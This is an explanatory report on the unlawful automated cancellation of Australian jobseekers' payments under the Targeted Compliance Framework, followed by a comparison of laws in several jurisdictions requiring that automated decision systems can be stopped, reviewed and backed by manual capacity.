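People who receive income support in Australia while looking for work usually have "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 DEWR has enforced these through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies heavily on software. More than two thirds of jobseekers deal with a provider, an outside organisation that DEWR pays to help them find work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two investigations by the federal complaints watchdog, describes how penalties build up:

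1. A jobseeker who misses a requirement without a valid reason receives a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone.
2. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the jobseeker to check that the requirements suit them. After the fifth, Services Australia, the welfare agency, makes its own assessment.
3. If Services Australia finds the jobseeker capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. Otherwise they return to the Green Zone.
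4. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third leads to cancellation, after which the jobseeker must wait four weeks and reapply.

In 2025 the main payment for most jobseekers was between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978. A cancellation therefore cost a jobseeker at least A$1,430, and few people on that income have savings to cover the loss.

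Jobseekers can also lose money without collecting five demerits. A single missed requirement can suspend a payment until the person gets back in touch, or "reconnects". If they do not reconnect within four weeks, the payment can be cancelled. Separate penalties apply to people who refuse a suitable job or lose one through their own conduct.

### A duty to cancel becomes a choice

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the social security law required officials to reduce or cancel a jobseeker's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the section's "must" to "may", so officials now had to decide whether a penalty was appropriate, even for someone without a reasonable excuse. The government's example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

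The software continued to work as before. A Services Australia officer decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment immediately. The law now required a decision about whether to cancel, but officers had no step at which to choose a different outcome, and the Ombudsman found that they did not consider one.

DEWR changed nothing because it had meant the amendment to support its existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that, as a result, the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia came closest to catching the problem in April 2021, when it asked what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting on its questions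 "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not expect any process to change, and Services Australia seems not to have pursued the matter.

Routine testing was unlikely to find the error because DEWR's testers compared the software with the department's own business rules, which nobody had updated either. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an independent review that DEWR commissioned, describes more than 370 business rules without consistent links to the law behind them. If the department had linked each rule to its section of the act, staff could have looked up section 42AF(2) in 2022 and found the code they needed to change.

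### Ten months between the warning and the halt

The main dates come from the Ombudsman's two reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising on another matter, raise the problem |
| Almost six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
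| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins to contact them |

Between April 2022 and the pause, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That is about 36 a month. If the cancellations were spread evenly, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' first warning, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

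The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He concluded that it knew enough by March 2024 to act without delay, and that it appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers by carrying on.

There is a good case for pausing cancellations at the first warning. At about A$1,450 a cancellation, a pause would have cost around A$50,000 a month in benefits, and DEWR could have ended it once lawyers confirmed the cancellations were lawful. An agency can't suspend a legal power every time a lawyer raises a doubt, but unlike most doubts, this one concerned money that decides whether someone can pay the rent.

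Instead of halting completely, DEWR could also have held each case until an officer had considered the person's circumstances, as the amended law required. At two hours a case, 36 cases a month would have taken about half a full-time job. The officer would have had to consider the circumstances before recording the failure, because the software left no time afterwards.

DEWR had responded slowly to problems with this software before. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found another with the same effect. DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The fixes introduced a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

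### Stopping one power leaves another running

The July 2024 pause covered cancellations for persistent failures but not those under section 42AM, which allows a suspended payment to be cancelled when someone fails to reconnect within four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that a further 45 jobseekers wrongly received automated cancellations under this section after the first pause. DEWR paused cancellations under section 42AM on 24 September 2024.

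Late that month it found that the software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong date. The period should have started when DEWR told the person to reconnect, but the software started it when the person learned of the original failure. This cut the time available by two days.

The 45 cannot be all the cancellations under section 42AM in those 82 days. The agencies made more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement by five welfare and legal groups. At that rate, there would have been about 18,000 between the two pauses. The Ombudsman does not explain how the 45 differed from the rest. The power DEWR left running affected far more people than the one it had stopped.

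DEWR then paused other powers one at a time, as its legal and technical reviews raised doubts about each. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) said the failures behind the March 2025 pauses had affected more than 10,000 people. The dates in the table come from DEWR, except the date of the second pause, which comes from the Ombudsman.

| Power | Paused | Position in late October 2026 |
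|---|---|---|
| Cancel for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancel for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancel or withhold payment after someone loses a job through their own conduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Reduce payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspend payment for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
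| Cancel payment for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspend payment for other failures | Never | In use throughout |

The first and last pauses were a year and a day apart. DEWR could have found the other powers much sooner by asking which parts of the software could stop a jobseeker's payment, but it had no diagram of the whole process. Deloitte found that staff had to reverse-engineer the software and its records to work out how it had decided an individual case.

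DEWR also had to keep the software from acting on the paused powers. In 2025, it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it was still manually pausing cancellations for persistent failures. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* says that in October that year it was strengthening its checks with Services Australia that staff were upholding the pauses. A manual halt depends on people intervening correctly for as long as it lasts, in this case more than two years.

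The letters also continued. On 7 February 2025, seven months after the first pause, Services Australia warned at least one jobseeker that their payment might be cancelled the next time they missed a requirement. DEWR did not update its guidelines for providers until June 2025. A jobseeker who believed such a letter might have skipped a doctor's appointment to attend an interview, even though their payment could not have been cancelled.

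### Suspensions continue

DEWR never paused ordinary suspensions. They affected nearly 240,000 people every three months, according to ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. The news agency AAP reported in June 2026 (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*) that the whole system would be offline for several months, but the five groups say software and providers could still suspend payments during that time.

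A suspension is milder than a cancellation because the person receives the full payment after reconnecting. Until then, they go without the money just as they would after a cancellation, and the payment may arrive too late to cover rent. The Ombudsman found that automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. He recommended giving people five days to reconnect or explain themselves before suspending their payments.

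The Antipoverty Centre's *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* criticises then secretary Natalie James for claiming that she could not immediately pause the compulsory activities. The centre points out that the government had paused them in 2022. DEWR may have feared that people would have no reason to stay in contact without suspensions, but the suspensions ran on software that Deloitte could give no assurance about. DEWR could have had a person confirm each suspension, at least for jobseekers with a known illness or no settled home.

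### What the independent review could not establish

Deloitte's report explains why the pauses lasted so long. The reviewers could not give assurance that the software worked as intended, that it followed the law, or that DEWR supervised it properly. The law required officials to use discretion in some decisions, but the reviewers received no record of anyone doing so. Programmers had made hurried changes for years, often without referring to the original design, and had not always followed the department's testing rules.

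Deloitte reissued the report on 26 September 2025 to correct errors in some citations and in its summary of Amato, a court case about Robodebt. Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings. That is believable for the findings about code and business rules, which are based on DEWR's documents, interviews and the software itself. The errors give more reason to distrust the report's survey of research and law. DEWR accepted the substance of the report, and the Ombudsman had independently reached similar conclusions about the missing discretion.

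### Compensating 964 people one by one

Australia had refunded 470,000 Robodebt debts in bulk, but DEWR reviewed each of these cancellations individually. It limited compensation to people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445.

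By DEWR's own test, about two thirds of these people should never have lost their payment. This is the best available measure of how much difference the missing decision made. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000. DEWR probably saved little by excluding them, given the cost of investigating cases up to three years old.

The Ombudsman also called the process unfair for other reasons. DEWR did not tell people in its first letter when or why the cancellation had happened. Anyone refused compensation had to find evidence from years earlier, and anyone with further losses, such as a penalty for missing a bill, had to make a second claim. Many would have found this difficult. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the providers' services, and 24 per cent of those affected had a recorded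 vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

Many more people may have a claim over section 42AM. Economic Justice Australia, a network of welfare lawyers, estimates that the agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. The Ombudsman has noted the concern without endorsing the number. DEWR argues that many of these people lost nothing, because it had contacted them up to four times and a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. But having a job three months later does not show that someone had an income when the payment stopped, and the cancellations could be unlawful even if people lost nothing.

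DEWR began a wider compensation programme in October 2026. DEWR says it is using its own data to find the people most likely to be eligible and inviting them in batches to claim, although anyone affected can apply without an invitation. Claims can cover non-financial loss, as the Ombudsman had wanted. But people still have to apply, so those who have moved or can't cope with a form may receive nothing.

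### The conditions for a restart

In August 2025 the secretary promised not to resume reducing or cancelling payments until it could be "clearly demonstrated" that the process complied with the law (DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025)). A year later her successor, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would return "once I am satisfied" that decisions and software would operate lawfully. Duggan's condition is easier to meet because an official can be satisfied by evidence that nobody else has seen.

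Duggan set 26 October 2026 as the date for two powers, provided that system testing and other checks succeeded. DEWR confirmed the decision on 19 October. Before the restart it made several changes:

- It deleted every recorded failure and lifted every active suspension.
- It corrected the dates used to calculate the four weeks, and fixed the notices that tell people to reconnect.
- Providers must declare that they are satisfied someone refused suitable work before they suspend the payment.
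- Provider staff must complete training before they can use the compliance functions.
- A new team monitors whether the framework continues to follow the law.

Deleting the old failures was the most valuable of these. Some of the records came from the faulty process and, if kept, could have counted towards new penalties. People already suspended for more than four weeks might also have faced cancellation on the first day.

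Under the restarted process, a jobseeker who misses a requirement or refuses suitable work has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If they do neither, DEWR suspends their payment and tells them how to reconnect. They then have four weeks to do so before DEWR may cancel the payment. If someone missed a requirement on 26 October, DEWR could not cancel their payment until about 30 November, so the first weeks of the restart could not show whether cancellations worked properly.

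### Why DEWR restarted in stages

Explaining DEWR's staged restart, Duggan told a Senate committee that the longer timetable reflected the "greater complexity" of making the elements lawful, Shepparton News reported. The powers still paused need new arrangements for human decisions, while the two that resumed mainly needed corrected dates, better notices and a declaration from providers.

This order makes sense for lawyers and programmers, but it starts with the function that affects the largest group of jobseekers. Before the pauses, the agencies cancelled about 440 payments a year for persistent failures and more than 80,000 for not reconnecting. A remaining fault in the restarted function could harm far more people than one in the functions still paused. DEWR could have limited that risk by starting with one programme or region.

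The five groups also doubt that there are enough staff to answer the phones. They say callers to the department's customer service line routinely wait more than three hours for help with penalties. Once cancellations return, a jobseeker who can't get through may miss the deadline for reconnecting.

DEWR's list of changes does not include having a person check each cancellation made for failure to reconnect. Such a check would be affordable, since spending ten minutes on each of 80,000 cases a year would take about eight full-time staff. The officers could try one more phone call and look for signs that the person was in hospital or had no address.

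### Adding human decisions in 2027

DEWR expects the other powers to return in the first quarter of 2027. They include powers to reduce or cancel payments for persistent failures, and to cancel payments for refusing or losing a job. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, with officials using discretion where the law requires it. Duggan promised to report progress before the end of 2026.

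The new step will help only if officials know enough about a jobseeker's circumstances to use it. An official who sees only "did not attend" will probably cancel the payment, even with a legal right to do otherwise. The Ombudsman watched Services Australia's interviews and found that providers' notes on a jobseeker's background were often minimal and generic. The result depended most on how well people could argue their own case to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that someone could not meet their requirements rested on newly disclosed information.

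DEWR will also need to record the reasons for each decision, including decisions not to cancel. If officials cancel in 99 per cent of cases, those records would help show whether they are using their discretion or approving cancellations without considering each case.

### The missing Digital Protections Framework

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legally binding set of safeguards for the use of technology in employment services. It must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted a version in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it to match the government-wide rules on automated decisions planned after the Robodebt inquiry.

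The Ombudsman rejected this reason. DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later, and meanwhile jobseekers had none of the protection Parliament had ordered. DEWR replied that it already had many of the safeguards, but those safeguards had not detected the unlawful cancellations.

DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it restarted the two powers, more than four years after Parliament imposed the duty. DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and section 40Y guidelines* describes the draft as principles-based and applies it to all federal employment services. Principles alone might not have caught the change from "must" to "may". A specific duty to test software against the law whenever the law changes would have been more likely to catch it.

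### The case for ending the scheme

The five groups want the government to abolish the framework, including suspensions, and compensate everyone affected. They argue that losing income support leaves people unable to pay for food or rent and does not help them find work. They also say the penalties disproportionately affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and that the scheme covers thousands of people with an intellectual disability. They believe better software cannot solve this because the penalties themselves cause the harm.

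DEWR replies that it must administer the law Parliament enacted, and that its work on the framework supports the "integrity and fairness" of employment services. The first point is weaker for the penalties that Parliament made discretionary in 2022. But an official who never used those powers again would in effect be repealing them, which is a decision for Parliament.

Even if DEWR can apply the penalties lawfully, they may not do any good. The Ombudsman noted that unemployment was already close to the level economists consider normal in a healthy economy, so many jobseekers were unlikely to find work however hard they tried. That weakens the case for penalising people for being unemployed, although the scheme formally penalises them for missing requirements.

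DEWR could use the pauses to gather better evidence on the effect of cancelling payments. For about two years, people who did not reconnect kept their right to a payment, while suspensions continued. DEWR could compare how many people attended appointments and found jobs before and during that period, allowing for changes in the labour market. If cancellations made no difference, the groups would have a strong argument that DEWR should not have restarted them. DEWR did not cite any such comparison when it announced the restart.

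## Legal duties to be able to stop (2019 to 2026)

Australia's employment department decided for itself when to pause its cancellations, and the Digital Protections Framework that might have guided it did not yet exist. Other governments have adopted rules on stopping automated decision systems since 2019. A rule can impose any of four duties:

- **A means of stopping:** someone must be able to interrupt the system or override its decisions.
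- **A duty to halt:** the organisation must stop using the system when it causes harm or breaks the rules.
- **Review on request:** a person affected by a decision can have a human look at it again.
- **Manual capacity:** the organisation must keep enough people, with the necessary skills, records and authority, to decide cases while the system is off.

A duty to halt an automated system protects people from wrong decisions but does not help people still waiting for a decision, who need the agency to be able to process cases manually. An agency could comply with the duty and still leave every new applicant without care, as happened in Arkansas.

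| Rule | Means of stopping | Duty to halt | Review on request | Manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive for federal departments | Human decides high-impact cases | No | Only through existing appeals | Continuity plan, but no minimum staffing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | No, only an explanation | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Staff can override decisions | Only "if appropriate" | Yes, within two weeks | Enough staff to oversee the system |
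| California's SB 947 (from July 2027) | No | No, only a ban on using unconfirmed output | No, the review comes before the decision | Someone to check dismissals |
| US memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies | Plan to discontinue | Yes, unless waived | Appeal process | No |
| US NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Contingency processes for suppliers' failures |

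### Canada requires continuity plans

Canada comes closest to requiring the capacity to do the work manually. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are. Departments must have recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a system at the highest levels is unavailable, but they need no continuity plan for a system at the lowest level.

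Earlier versions of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making were more concrete. The Government of Canada's 2021 text required "contingency systems and/or processes", which the law firm Osler summarised as contingency plans and backup systems. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, later listed contingency planning among the directive's challenges and risks. The next version called for "strategies, plans and/or measures", which a department can satisfy with a document. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes as concerning transparency, accountability, testing and monitoring, so the continuity duty probably survives.

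A plan to restore the software from a backup would seem to comply. Such a plan is enough for a two-day outage but useless if a department has stopped the software because its decisions are wrong. Canada's payroll department made this mistake with the Phoenix pay system, whose contingency plan mostly covered outages.

Two other requirements may support a manual fallback more than the continuity plan does. For high-impact decisions, a human must make the final decision, so a department should always have officials with the authority to decide, which the Arkansas nurses lacked. There may still be too few of them, because an official who needs five minutes to approve a recommendation may need an hour to decide without one. Departments that use proprietary software must also receive and keep every released version, which gives them earlier versions to roll back to.

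The directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, but it does not require them to halt anything, and it does not specify what to do if the outcomes are bad.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act has the clearest duties to stop. It places them on the provider, which develops a system, and on the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a benefits agency discovers that its AI system is wrongly refusing disabled applicants. Three articles would then apply:

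1. Under Article 14, the provider must have designed the system so that the agency's staff can override or reverse its output. Staff must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the text published by the European Commission.
2. Under Article 26(5), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agency must tell the provider and the supervising authority without undue delay, and suspend its use of the system.
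3. Under Article 20, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform to the Act.

The threshold for suspension is fairly low. The agency needs only "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Under a similar test, the Australian department might have had to pause its cancellations when its lawyers first warned it.

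Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state". This is easy to interpret for a machine such as a saw, which can't cut anyone once it stops turning. It is much less obvious for a system that grants benefits, where the safe state might be a provisional payment. Article 14(4) does not define the safe state for such a system, and a provider can't decide it alone, because whether a payment continues by default depends on the agency and its governing law.

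Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people could stop the system, but the Act does not require the agency to have enough staff to decide the cases that arrive afterwards. It also does not create a general right to human review, although people can ask for an explanation of some decisions. The EU's data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention in certain decisions made entirely by software.

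None of the three articles is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them that summer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates:

| Systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, eligibility for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
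| AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I | Machinery, medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 20 and 26 belong to the same group of duties as Article 14 and are postponed with it. Almost everything in HR and case handling falls under Annex III, so employers and agencies have 16 more months to comply. They could use the time to find out who would decide cases during a suspension.

### Closing a platform worker's account

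A digital labour platform is a company that assigns work such as deliveries or taxi rides through an app. The EU Platform Work Directive aims to improve protection for more than 28 million people who work this way, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on the directive's implementation in Germany. The directive's rules on automated decisions cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

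A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end the contract. On paper, this requires more than checking the software's recommendation. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the training and authority to override decisions.

A worker can ask for an explanation and then for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Two weeks is a long wait for a courier whose account is closed, because the directive does not generally require the platform to restore it during the review.

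Platforms that find a high risk of discrimination in an automated system, or find that its decisions infringed workers' rights, must take steps to prevent such decisions in future. These steps include, "if appropriate", changing the system or ceasing to use it. A platform will nearly always prefer to change the software, and often that will be enough.

The staffing rule covers oversight but not the platform's ordinary work. That is sensible, because no team of people could assign thousands of deliveries an hour by hand, though they could decide which accounts to close.

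Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, predicted uncertainty ahead of the deadline, and Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) was still tracking countries' progress in April. Hungary had not yet taken any steps, according to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline can't normally enforce these rights against a platform.

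### What a human must do in California

Starting in July 2027, California will require a person to corroborate discipline and dismissals based primarily on software. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the employee's file that they were on protected leave, the employer may not use the program's output to dismiss them.

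SB 947 sets no minimum time or training for the human reviewer and does not require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. In June 2026 the bill still required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version requires only corroboration, and the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If those data are wrong, a quick check of them could confirm the mistake.

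After making the decision, the employer must send the employee a separate notice stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must also name a contact for more information. The employee can ask for a description of their own data but has no right to a second review.

An employer could try to avoid these rules by arguing that the software was only one factor in the decision. The law does not define "primarily relies", which is likely to cause litigation, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system in a disciplinary case, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

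The law never requires an employer to switch off a system because it makes too many mistakes. If a program recommends 100 dismissals and the reviewer rejects 90, the employer may run it again the next month. The employer would have to stop using any system to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, because the law bans those uses. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief while investigating a complaint. Such an order could keep someone in their job and might in some cases suspend the use of a system, though the text does not mention a shutdown.

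Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, which would not worry a large employer. The possibility of reinstatement is a stronger deterrent. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the commissioner's remedies.

SB 947 is narrow because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, and wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill covered hiring and independent contractors, which the new law does not. Legislators removed protections for gig workers (ITPro, 2026, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*), so a self-employed courier in Los Angeles has no right to human review under SB 947 if an app closes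 their account.

### What US agencies did at the 2026 deadline

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets out how federal agencies are to manage "high-impact" AI. According to The National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, privacy or safety.

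Agencies must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI if it performs badly, until it complies again. If they can't reduce the risks properly, they must stop using it. The law firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* adds that an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements.

The duty applies only to the AI function, not to the rest of the information system. An agency could switch off a program that scores benefit claims while keeping the application forms and case records available and continuing payments. This makes a manual fallback easier because staff can still open the files. But the memorandum does not require the agency to have staff who can score the claims themselves.

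The Biden administration's memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, had come closer to requiring this. It told agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions and have a human decide instead, where practicable. An agency that offers this choice needs staff who can decide cases by hand on any given day, so it learns quickly if they have forgotten how. M-25-21 dropped the opt-out but kept many of the other safeguards.

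Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 of them what they had done. Some of the answers, with details from the agencies' own published lists of AI uses, were:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or returned them to development |
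| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every non-compliant use; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use after a pilot; gave no details of an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another did not yet meet all the requirements |
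| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services | Gave no answer and published no updated list |

The deadline led to some halts, but nobody can tell how many were difficult. An agency loses very little by retiring a pilot project, for example. FedScoop does not identify any halted system that decided benefits or personnel cases, or report whether staff had to take over any work.

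Reclassifying a use is the easiest way to comply, but it can be legitimate. An assistant that drafts emails, for example, is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. The five departments that gave no answer are more worrying. They include Homeland Security, which was using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement, and Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicaid. HHS (2025) and OPM, the federal personnel office, had each published a compliance plan with a section on terminating non-compliant AI. By then, a partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but one policy analyst pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024.

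Claimants have little power to enforce the deadline. The memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A person refused a benefit by a non-compliant system would need to challenge the refusal under another law.

### The voluntary NIST framework

Most private employers in the United States have no general duty to be able to stop an automated decision system. Many look instead to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, published in 2023. The framework covers all kinds of AI.

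The framework recommends that organisations have working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. Diallo's employer, whose software dismissed him by mistake, lacked both. Other recommendations cover appeals, safe decommissioning and recovery from unforeseen risks.

The framework is less specific about manual work. It calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers, which would have helped the employers that lost their payroll software in 2021. But an organisation could meet this by choosing a second supplier and keeping no manual capacity.

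Employers can adopt the framework selectively, and nobody checks the results. It may be most useful as a source of contract terms, because an employer that writes a particular recommendation into its contract with an HR supplier can then enforce it.

### Systems that fall outside the AI rules

Most of these rules would not cover many of the systems in the main cases, including Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt, because those systems did not use AI. The EU AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and M-25-21 applies only to AI. California's definition is only somewhat wider.

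Canada's directive is the exception because it names rules-based systems as well as machine learning, so a simple program that refuses benefits needs the same safeguards as a neural network that does so. This is the better approach because a claimant who loses their income is harmed just as much whichever kind of software made the decision.

The major halts so far have relied on ordinary law. Danish lawyers found breaches of administrative and data protection law, an Arkansas judge enforced the state's rule-making procedure, and Australian officials had failed to use a discretion Parliament had given them. Agencies therefore can't plan only for the halts AI laws require, because a court applying a much older statute can stop a system the day it rules, without considering who will do the work.

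### Should the law require manual capacity?

None of these rules requires an organisation to show that it can decide cases without its software. There is a good argument for requiring this, at least for urgent decisions, such as those on first payments of income support.

Manual capacity would also make a duty to halt more effective. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer is the first to judge whether a system may be causing harm. A manager who has nobody to take over the work has a strong incentive to decide that the evidence is not yet good enough, and a working fallback makes it easier to stop early.

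The cost depends on how much manual capacity the law requires, and no legislature should require enough to handle every case. To decide all 1,000 of its daily cases by hand, the example agency would need 167 caseworkers, 117 more than it has. At $70,000 a year each, the extra staff would cost about $8.2 million a year. If the agency had one 20-day halt in 20 years, it would spend $164 million to avoid a backlog of 14,000 cases, or nearly $12,000 a case.

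Requiring only enough manual capacity for urgent cases is far more reasonable. The agency's existing staff can decide 300 cases a day, which is enough if no more than 30 per cent of cases are urgent. Weekly practice would take the equivalent of fewer than two full-time posts. The agency could leave routine reviews until the system restarts, and would need no manual capacity for penalties or automated dismissals.

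Small organisations can fairly complain that keeping the written instructions up to date takes a larger share of their staff time. If the work takes ten days a year, that is about 0.1 per cent of the working time of 50 caseworkers, but more than 2 per cent for a small council with two. The council may also have only one person who understands the rules, and that person may be ill when the system stops. Neighbouring councils could share instructions and lend one another staff, provided they use the same rules and can open one another's records. A law could allow such arrangements instead of exempting small councils, because their residents need their rent paid just as urgently.

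Small size can also make manual work easier. An employer with 15 staff could calculate everyone's pay by hand in five hours, at 20 minutes each, if it had a recent copy of the hours and pay rates. SB 947 applies to employers of every size, as CDF Labor Law points out, but the work of review rises with the number of decisions, so a firm that dismisses two people a year would have to corroborate at most two dismissals. Newsom's objection to the 2025 bill was stronger because firms that never dismissed anyone would still have had to give notices about every harmless tool.

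Critics could also argue that requiring agencies to keep manual capacity would discourage useful automation. If an agency can decide claims in a day with software and a month without it, claimants lose more from a delayed launch than from an occasional halt. This is a good reason to limit the duty to urgent decisions, but a weaker argument against having any duty, because two posts are a small cost for an agency with 50 caseworkers.

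The greater danger is that organisations would write a plan and never test it, as Canada did with its Phoenix payroll system. A useful law would require them to test the plan and publish the results. For example, staff could decide 50 closed cases a year again without the software, and the organisation could report how many they got right and how long they took. Regulators could then see which organisations were able to return to manual work.

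A law requiring that an automated system can be stopped would also have to settle who may decide cases, and by what method, while the system is off. Nobody had settled this in Arkansas. A regulation that names software as the basis for an award should also name an alternative, and any outside authority that has to approve the software should approve the alternative at the same time.

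## How a halt, a rollback and a restart are built

An organisation with a legal duty to stop an automated decision system must still decide which part of it to switch off. Most cases pass through five steps: the organisation receives the case, software scores it, the score leads to a decision, a notice goes to the person, and the decision takes effect. Switching off one step does not affect cases that have already passed it.

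Suppose a benefits agency's software picks 100 payments a day for cancellation, and each case moves forward one step a day. If staff switch off the scoring one evening, 100 cases already have a score, another 100 have a decision, and 100 more have reached the letter stage. Unless someone stops those cases too, 300 people will lose their benefits over the next three days, although the agency believes it has halted the system.

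### What a stop at each step catches

| Step stopped | What the stop catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Cases that have not arrived yet | Every case already inside; applicants may also miss a deadline |
| Scoring | Cases without a score | Scores already waiting for a decision |
| Decision | Scores that would have led to decisions | Decisions waiting for a letter or for their start date |
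| Notice | Letters and emails not yet sent | The decision itself, which may take effect without the person knowing |
| Effect | Payment cuts, dismissals and account closures still to come | Those that have already happened, and letters announcing ones that no longer will |

Stopping the process at its last step protects the most people from a harmful decision, so it usually makes sense to start there and work backwards. Stopping only the notices is the worst choice, because people lose money without knowing why and may run out of time to appeal.

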